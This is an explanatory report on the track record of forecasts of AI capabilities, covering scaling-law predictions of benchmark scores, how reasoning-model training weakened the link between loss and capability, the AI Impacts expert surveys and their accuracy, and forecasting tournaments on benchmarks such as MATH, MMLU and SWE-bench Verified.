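### How often forecasts of test scores work

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method, which has two steps. The researcher first fits a curve that predicts loss from compute, then another that predicts the benchmark score from loss. The first curve worked for GPT-4. Lourie and colleagues examined the second, using an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. In the best case, the scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and the line is easy to extend to larger models.

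Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. These tasks included popular tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

Seemingly minor choices can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues used a conversational question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. As loss fell, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner if loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so if it was measured on computer code. The researchers also compared ten tasks that two separate projects had both used, and the trends differed on three. On one test of common sense, scores rose steadily as loss fell in one project but not in the other, which had offered fewer answer choices.

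The 39% figure is the share of trends that had a regular shape. It doesn't measure how far predictions missed, so it doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts about leading models will fail. The second project's models had at most a billion parameters, and models that small score close to chance on many tests. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice and think better techniques might overcome the difficulties.

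*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports average prediction errors on 66 tasks. S-shaped curves fitted to the loss missed the model's accuracy by 3.56 percentage points, while a neural network that also used the model's earlier scores on the task missed by 1.99 points. These errors are small, but the network was extending a series of known scores. Predicting how a model with a thousand times the compute will perform, before its training has begun, is much harder.

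Loss is a better guide to capabilities when developers keep the training text the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that models trained on the same text and with the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. A company can often meet this condition when comparing its own models, but an outsider comparing several companies' models usually can't.

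Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models and trained no new ones. The study assumes that each model has a few underlying abilities and that each family of models has its own efficiency at turning compute into those abilities. Under these assumptions, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves. GPT-4's performance as an agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task, could also be predicted from its scores on simpler tests. Because this kind of prediction needs those scores, the model must already exist. The method is therefore useful to a developer before an expensive or dangerous test, but of little use to a planner who needs a year's warning.

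*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score. Each used either the model's training compute or its release date to predict the score, directly or by first predicting a measure of general ability. The two measures were a single number summarising scores on many benchmarks and an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

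Developers often make a model smaller than Hoffmann's formula recommends and train it on more text, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. To make compute comparable across models, Pimpale and colleagues followed a method that David Owen published in 2024 and replaced each model's compute with the lowest amount that could have given the same loss.

To test the six methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They then fitted each method to the earlier groups to predict the next one, starting with the first group alone. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points. This error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more.

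| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods did not use compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a release date reflects better algorithms as well as greater compute. They also warn that these errors are noisy, because only a few models counted as leading ones. Still, errors of 8 to 20 points are large for anyone trying to predict whether a model will pass a threshold.

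For their real forecasts, they used release date and Elo rating, partly because most developers no longer publish their training compute. In February 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, and 66% on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark. The best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, so the forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. The median forecasts in the 2025 survey missed in the same directions, by 7 and 20 points. A simple formula was slightly more accurate than the typical respondent, but two benchmarks are too few to show that it would be again.

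Pimpale and colleagues also made lower forecasts, of 54% and 55%, for models in a plain setup without special instructions or extra computing time. These can't be scored against the records, which came from more elaborate setups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% in another team's setup. To predict the higher score, even someone who knew everything about the model's training would have needed to predict how much work other people would put into getting good results from it.

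### What reinforcement learning changed

When OpenAI released GPT-4, forecasters could largely ignore what happened after pretraining. OpenAI compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that, on average, both versions did equally well on the multiple-choice parts of exams. If compute determines the result of pretraining, and pretraining determines the exam score, then forecasters may be able to predict the score from compute.

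Governments also benefited from this predictability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators could track who was buying large amounts of computing power and energy, and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be.

Reasoning models broke the link between pretraining compute and performance. Epoch AI estimates that the new training methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with the new methods would perform as well as one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with older methods. A forecaster who knew only the pretraining compute would have badly underestimated the cheaper model.

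In December 2026 Kaplan published figures that show the effect on particular models. The table uses values from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's losses can't be compared with those of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
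|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 should have added less than one point, but the score rose by 22. GPT-4.5 also scores 12 points less than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so ranking the two by loss gives the wrong order.

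The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Some of the detail may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and may not have corrected for this. But anyone who had predicted capabilities in 2023 from loss alone would have expected almost no progress, even if they had known exactly what future losses would be.

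Loss is still relevant. Among Anthropic's more recent models, it fell from 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, while the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an unreleased model from August scored 1.6 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss, at 0.238 against 0.243. Pachocki argues that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a model's loss might limit how much later training can achieve, but nobody has published a formula for that limit. The relationship between loss and the index isn't stable either. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, but the index has not sped up to match.

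Loss can also fail to track capability for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. This problem matters more for limiting loss than for forecasting with it, since a developer has little reason to distort a number that nobody regulates.

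Compute has become an even weaker guide than loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed so much that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that set new records. Several of the year's strongest models were therefore below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York both use in their laws on frontier AI.

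One alternative to predicting a single score from compute is to estimate the highest score a developer could realistically reach with a given amount of it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes this approach because models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently after further training. This estimate is often more useful for safety, because planners need to know what the most skilful developer could do, not the average one. But it still depends on which training methods exist at the time.

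In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how quickly those methods improve, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study predicts each model's capability index from its pretraining loss and release date, which together account for 90% of the variation in the index. Among models with the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

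Adding a release date restores much of the accuracy that the method lost because of reinforcement learning. The original scaling law needed only the developer's own small models, but to predict future models, Ivanov's version also has to assume that training methods will keep improving at the rate of the previous eighteen months. Small training runs cannot test that assumption.

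## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The research group AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI researchers might have some idea how quickly the field will find better training methods, which small training runs can't show. Many questions stayed almost the same between rounds, so the series shows both how accurate the predictions were and how much researchers changed their minds.

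### Who answered and what they predicted

AI Impacts sends the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors and received 352 replies, a response rate of 21% (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In the summer of 2022, 738 of about 4,271 researchers replied, or 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues recruited from six publication venues, up from two, offered participants $50 each and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

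Most participants in 2016 worked at universities. In 2023, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore probably under-represents the researchers who see the strongest models before release, although Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large effect on the results.

Many of the questions concern specific tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical employee of a clothing shop. The 2016 survey included 32 of these tasks and the 2023 survey included 39, and each participant received four at random. Participants predicted when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get a system to do it within a year if the lab chose to.

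This definition makes the predictions harder to score, because a task can be feasible for years without any lab attempting it. When a lab releases a system that can do the task, the task may already have been feasible a year earlier.

### From individual answers to a single date

The organisers asked half of the participants in how many years the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the year question), and the other half how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the probability question).

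Either way, each person supplied three points linking a date to a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's points to get a probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The survey papers call this the median date, but it isn't the middle participant's answer. Suppose three people give a task an 80%, 50% and 5% chance of being feasible by 2030. The middle person's date is 2030, but the average probability by then is only 45%, so the combined date is later.

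AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that combining answers by their median instead of their average changes the result greatly, while fitting a more flexible curve changes it very little.

The two ways of asking often give different dates, though they should agree. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers for one task, writing a history essay that would earn a high grade at secondary school. People asked for a year gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2023, seven years away. Those asked for a probability gave it a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, by 2036. The organisers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so the 13-year gap almost certainly comes from the question rather than a difference in expertise. The combined date was 2026.

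The probability question usually produces later dates, but not always. Patrick Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 predictions for AI Impacts' blog, found that it gave later dates for five of ten tasks, the same date for three and earlier dates for two. Grace and colleagues don't know which question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The combined date therefore depends on this equal weighting as well as on the researchers' knowledge.

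### Which milestones arrived, and when

The writer Scott Alexander also graded the predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*. The table uses his and Levermore's verdicts, with later evidence for mathematics. The first column of dates shows the combined forecasts from 2016, the next shows median answers to the 2016 year question, and the 2022 column shows the medians that Alexander reports.

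| Milestone | 2016, combined | 2016, year question | 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021, disputed |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, disputed |
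| Write a high-grade school essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023, disputed |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Disputed in 2023 |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft II | 2022 | 2021 | 2025 | Near miss in 2019, disputed |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by mid-2023 |
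| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Largely in 2026 |

In the 2023 round, the combined date for proving theorems was 2045. For every other task in the table it was 2033 or earlier.

The poker forecast is the easiest to score. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em, and all three of Alexander's judges accepted this as proof that AI had reached the milestone.

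Whether Codex, an OpenAI model, had met the Python milestone by 2021 depends on how the word "given" is read. Codex could write a program that sorts a list, but the survey describes a system that is "given" only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, and the public code Codex had trained on included many sorting programs. Codex met the milestone if "given" refers only to the instructions for the task, but not if it also includes the training data.

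The graders disagreed about the evidence on essays. Levermore ruled in February 2023 that AI had not reached the milestone. By then, one teacher had marked two of ChatGPT's history essays as below average. Alexander counted the milestone as reached that year. He counted the transcription milestone as achieved when he graded the 2016 round, but not when he graded the 2022 round. OpenAI's Whisper model was close to professional transcribers in 2022, but the milestone also requires coping with a variety of accents and a noisy room.

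Both graders judged that AI could not yet translate well enough. Some bilingual people who had tried it thought they still translated better, but another found that it usually translated better than he did, except with idioms. These judgments are about models that are now several generations old.

The StarCraft question is hard to score because it asked about feasibility. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outperformed 99.8% of human players, but it could not reliably beat the very best, and it received data from the game instead of watching the screen as the survey required. DeepMind had also limited how fast it could act. With another year's work and no speed limit, it might well have met the standard, but no one tried, so a scorer can only guess.

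The song milestone has a similar problem. It requires a song "good enough" for the Top 40, but chart position also depends on the artist's fame and on marketing, so a good enough song could fail to chart. The laundry forecast is easier to judge. No robot had met the standard by mid-2023, so the date forecast in the 2016 survey was too early.

### Why the 2016 forecasts looked good and the experts were still surprised

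On the whole, Alexander judged the 2016 dates "just right". He counted six milestones that came before their median date and six that came later or were overdue. His table has seven or eight in the late group, depending on whether a six-month delay counts, but the overall result is much the same.

Levermore calculated a Brier score for all 32 milestones, using the year question. To allow for the definition of "feasible", he compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, with the probabilities for 5.5 years. The experts had expected about nine milestones to be reached by then, and ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. The score would have been worse if every date had been later or earlier by a factor of 1.5.

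The result is less impressive when compared with giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32), which would have scored 0.22. By this measure the experts were right about the overall pace, but their opinions about which tasks would come first barely improved their score. If the essay milestone counts as achieved, their score rises to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for a constant 28%. Levermore's method is a little harsh on the experts, because it rounds most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

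The order in which AI reached the milestones explains the weak result. According to Alexander's table, nine milestones had median dates of 2022 or earlier, and AI had reached four of them by the end of 2022. It had also reached six of the 23 with later dates. The five overdue milestones were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, folding laundry and telephone banking. Five of the six early ones involved language or code.

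In 2023, Ajeya Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. She agreed with Alexander that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but pointed out that they had underestimated the speed of progress on language and programming and overestimated it on games and robots. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so good overall calibration is of little help to someone preparing for the risks of language models in particular.

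Her case also rests on the 2022 round, which went much worse. By mid-2023, nine of the 32 milestones had happened, all before their 2022 median dates. That count proves little by itself, because the earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could have been late yet. The stronger evidence is that the experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Even if they had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance, only about three should have happened by then if the forecasts were well calibrated.

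Three of the nine, including poker and Python, had happened before the survey began. Some participants may have assumed that nobody would ask them to predict something that already existed. But this can't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than four months after the survey closed. By the survey's definition, those five were probably already feasible, so the right answer was zero years, but the experts had expected them to take between four and ten.

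Alexander suspects that many participants didn't work out a date, but chose a wait that sounded about right for a task of that difficulty. If so, their accuracy could depend on when they were asked. A task that sounds moderately hard might get "seven years" in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and if it arrives in 2023, only the 2016 answer is right.

The data partly fit this theory. Predicted dates moved back by a median of three years between the two rounds. They would not have moved if the experts had kept their original dates, and would have moved back six years if the experts had kept predicting the same wait. Some of the delay was reasonable, since the predicted dates for several games and laundry had passed without AI managing them. But just before ChatGPT appeared, the experts also moved back their dates for AI answering simple factual questions by 5.5 years, and questions with no definite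 answer by six.

After ChatGPT's release, researchers changed their predicted dates for the milestones surprisingly little. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Their forecast for AI as a whole changed far more.

### When machines will outperform people at everything

The survey's best-known question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both are about what will be feasible, not when employers will replace people. The table shows the combined forecasts.

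| Forecast | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier. Over the next fourteen months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues checked whether surveying researchers from more venues in 2023 could explain the jump. Participants from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else, so the change seems to be real.

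The large revision shows how easily the central date could change, but it doesn't prove that the 2022 forecast was badly calibrated. Experts should change their minds when they learn something important, and the 2022 forecast was wide enough to include a 10% chance by 2029. A planner who adopted the central date in 2022 would have had about 37 years to prepare. By late 2023, the revised date was only 24 years away. Probably few of the people surveyed in 2022 gave much weight to the possibility that a chatbot released that autumn would change their colleagues' forecasts so much.

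The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than recent news about AI. In 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, a gap about five times the shift that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. This makes little sense, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. In 2016, among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance of machines reaching this level within 20 years was 10% for every task and 0.01% for every occupation.

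Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Participants answered the occupation question after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Some may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions. Even on the task question alone, the date forecast in the 2023 survey was 17 years away for participants asked for a year and 34 years away for those asked for a probability.

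Groups of researchers also disagreed, which the combined date does not show. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. By 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia expected this only 11 years earlier than everyone else did. The 2016 gap is hard to explain if both groups were drawing on the same technical knowledge.

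### The 2024 round

The fourth round took place in December 2024, three months after the release of the first public reasoning model, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part. One question was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median answer of about 2054.

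The combined date in the 2023 round was 2050. If AI Impacts calculated both figures the same way, researchers expected the milestone slightly later after a year of progress that included the arrival of reasoning models.

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month the forecasts came out, although formal validation could take several years. AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The median date therefore looks about 28 years too late, and under the survey's definition the task may have been feasible as early as September 2025. The full wording requires the system to work "without more input from humans", so a strict score would depend on how much help mathematicians gave it. But even if the first fully independent solution were still several years away, the median would be more than twenty years too late.

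The error extended beyond academics with no forecasting experience. Todd, who writes about AI progress and was more optimistic about it than most forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the September solution holds up, the Brier penalty for that forecast will be 0.86, close to the maximum of 1.

A forecast that gives a 50% chance by 2054 still leaves some probability for 2026, and one missed question can't show that a whole survey is badly calibrated. The theorem and Millennium questions also don't count as two separate failures, because the same improvement in mathematical reasoning brought both dates forward. But researchers put mathematics among the slowest areas in every round, so someone who used their dates to decide which capabilities could wait would have left mathematics until last.

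## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys gained nothing by being right, and most had little practice in stating probabilities. Forecasting tournaments address both problems by scoring everyone's answers, usually offering prizes, and often recruiting people who have predicted other events well. The approach has a good record in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Tournaments and platforms have done less well on AI capabilities.

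### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on the prediction platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. The other two tested vision. In Something Something v2, a system must recognise what people are doing in short videos, and in the robust version of CIFAR-10, it must classify small photographs altered to fool it.

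| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In one year, AI made almost as much progress as they had expected in four. Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had found the forecast for 2025 surprisingly high.

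The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on when Google published one result. Google announced the record-breaking score of its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had waited until 1 July, the best published score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been almost six points too high. The forecast would have misled a planner either way, because Google would already have had the model.

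The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, and it also expected much slower progress, even without that limit. The score Minerva reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

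Forecasters had reasons to be less certain. When the contest opened, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so the low scores were weak evidence of how hard it would be for a model trained for mathematics. On an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first results. Forecasters who had looked at how scores on other new benchmarks changed might still have expected a low score, but they would have given a jump like Minerva's more than a tiny probability.

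In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the next deadline, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with other people's. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a lower score a 41% chance. The best MMLU score rose to 86.4%, his 66th percentile. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a platform where anyone can submit predictions, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, although they had a month longer to decide. Their median for MMLU in July had been 72.5%. Steinhardt called this too low at the time because he calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%.

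Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. Afterwards, he attributed about 11 points to GPT-4's size and training, and another eight to a step in which researchers trained it on correct solutions set out line by line. The researchers had meant this step only to make the solutions easier to check, not to teach the model new skills. Steinhardt had considered similar techniques but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. His total was close partly because his omissions and overestimates offset each other.

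A participant in both the Hypermind contest and a larger tournament in 2022 commented under Steinhardt's review that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Forecasts of the next year's benchmark scores are partly guesses about models that companies have already trained. A government that wanted better short-range forecasts might gain more from access to companies' unreleased results than from a larger prize pool.

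### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Two or four benchmarks are too few to reveal a general bias. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a much broader set of forecasts from Metaculus, with 111 questions that looked between six months and more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, using the platform's combined forecast when each question closed.

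To look for bias, Prieto recorded the percentile of the forecast at which each true value fell. For an unbiased forecaster, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. They were spread evenly across all the questions combined, but this hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but this error was small enough that it could be due to chance.

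The overestimates are less informative about AI than the underestimates. Some compute questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto points out that these machines mostly run scientific simulations, and that some of the fastest have none of the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how quickly a field is growing. Only the benchmark questions directly measured capabilities, and most of them came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards. Forecasters therefore tended to underestimate progress even before the public took much interest in language models.

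Metaculus used a form of the logarithmic score in which higher is better. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over every permitted value earns zero. The tournament's average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

The difference is large, but it depends partly on the range of answers the organisers allowed. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a score will land in a particular 20-point band, and is right. The forecast gives the true value five times the probability density of an even spread if the question allows values from 0 to 100, but only twice the density if it allows 0 to 40, so the same precision earns a lower score. Prieto offers two other possible explanations, that AI questions are harder or that forecasters worked on them less carefully. An earlier Metaculus tournament with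 leading forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on its 11 questions about quantities, which suggests that AI isn't always as hard to forecast as the score of 0.701 implies.

Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts for about two years ahead scored worse than those for less than a year. But the score is relative to the range of answers a question permits, so a longer-term question with a wider range can earn the same score despite a larger error. The number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100 per question, did not make a difference.

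Prieto thought that none of the worst misses came from a paper that appeared just before the deadline, as Minerva did. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. The forecasters were often wrong about the most likely value and also much too sure that the true value couldn't be far lower.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

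Poor results from an open platform might only reflect who was forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited forecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) took part, along with 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Over four months and four stages, they earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their final changes by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

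The organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text. The Olympiad is an annual mathematics competition for school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

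| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The threshold on each benchmark is the result itself, so these should not be scored as ordinary yes/no forecasts. If the percentages are the chances of progress at least this fast, a perfectly calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 0.1% chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' and about a 4% chance of one as low as the experts'. But three of the four benchmarks test language or mathematics, so better language models would raise scores on all three, and the fourth is closely related. If all four outcomes were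 perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. Both groups expected too little progress, but the evidence that the experts were badly calibrated is weak.

The superforecasters erred partly because they were unaware of recent results. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they failed to account for Minerva, and notes that they may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts in the later stages. The experts were more likely to know about the result already, and their final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast.

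Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Worse forecasts on other topics cancelled out the experts' advantage on AI. For example, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million.

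In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, but they may also have been optimistic about their own field, as the climate specialists were, at a time when AI happened to advance quickly. Four related AI outcomes are not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

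Both groups were far more accurate than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

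This result needs careful reading because the 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks. On MATH, it would have produced a forecast of 50.3% for 2024, when even the experts' median forecast of 80% was too low. Trend continuation is the more relevant baseline, and neither the crowd nor its individual members showed that they could improve on it.

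The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, including those from AI. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. On this evidence, someone's success in forecasting benchmark scores is not a reason to give more weight to their views on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

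### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, forecasters seemed to have corrected the bias. AI Digest, an online project that follows AI progress, organised the 2025 survey of 421 people. The median forecasts were close on FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, but far too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, on a scale where 1 is the performance of human experts.

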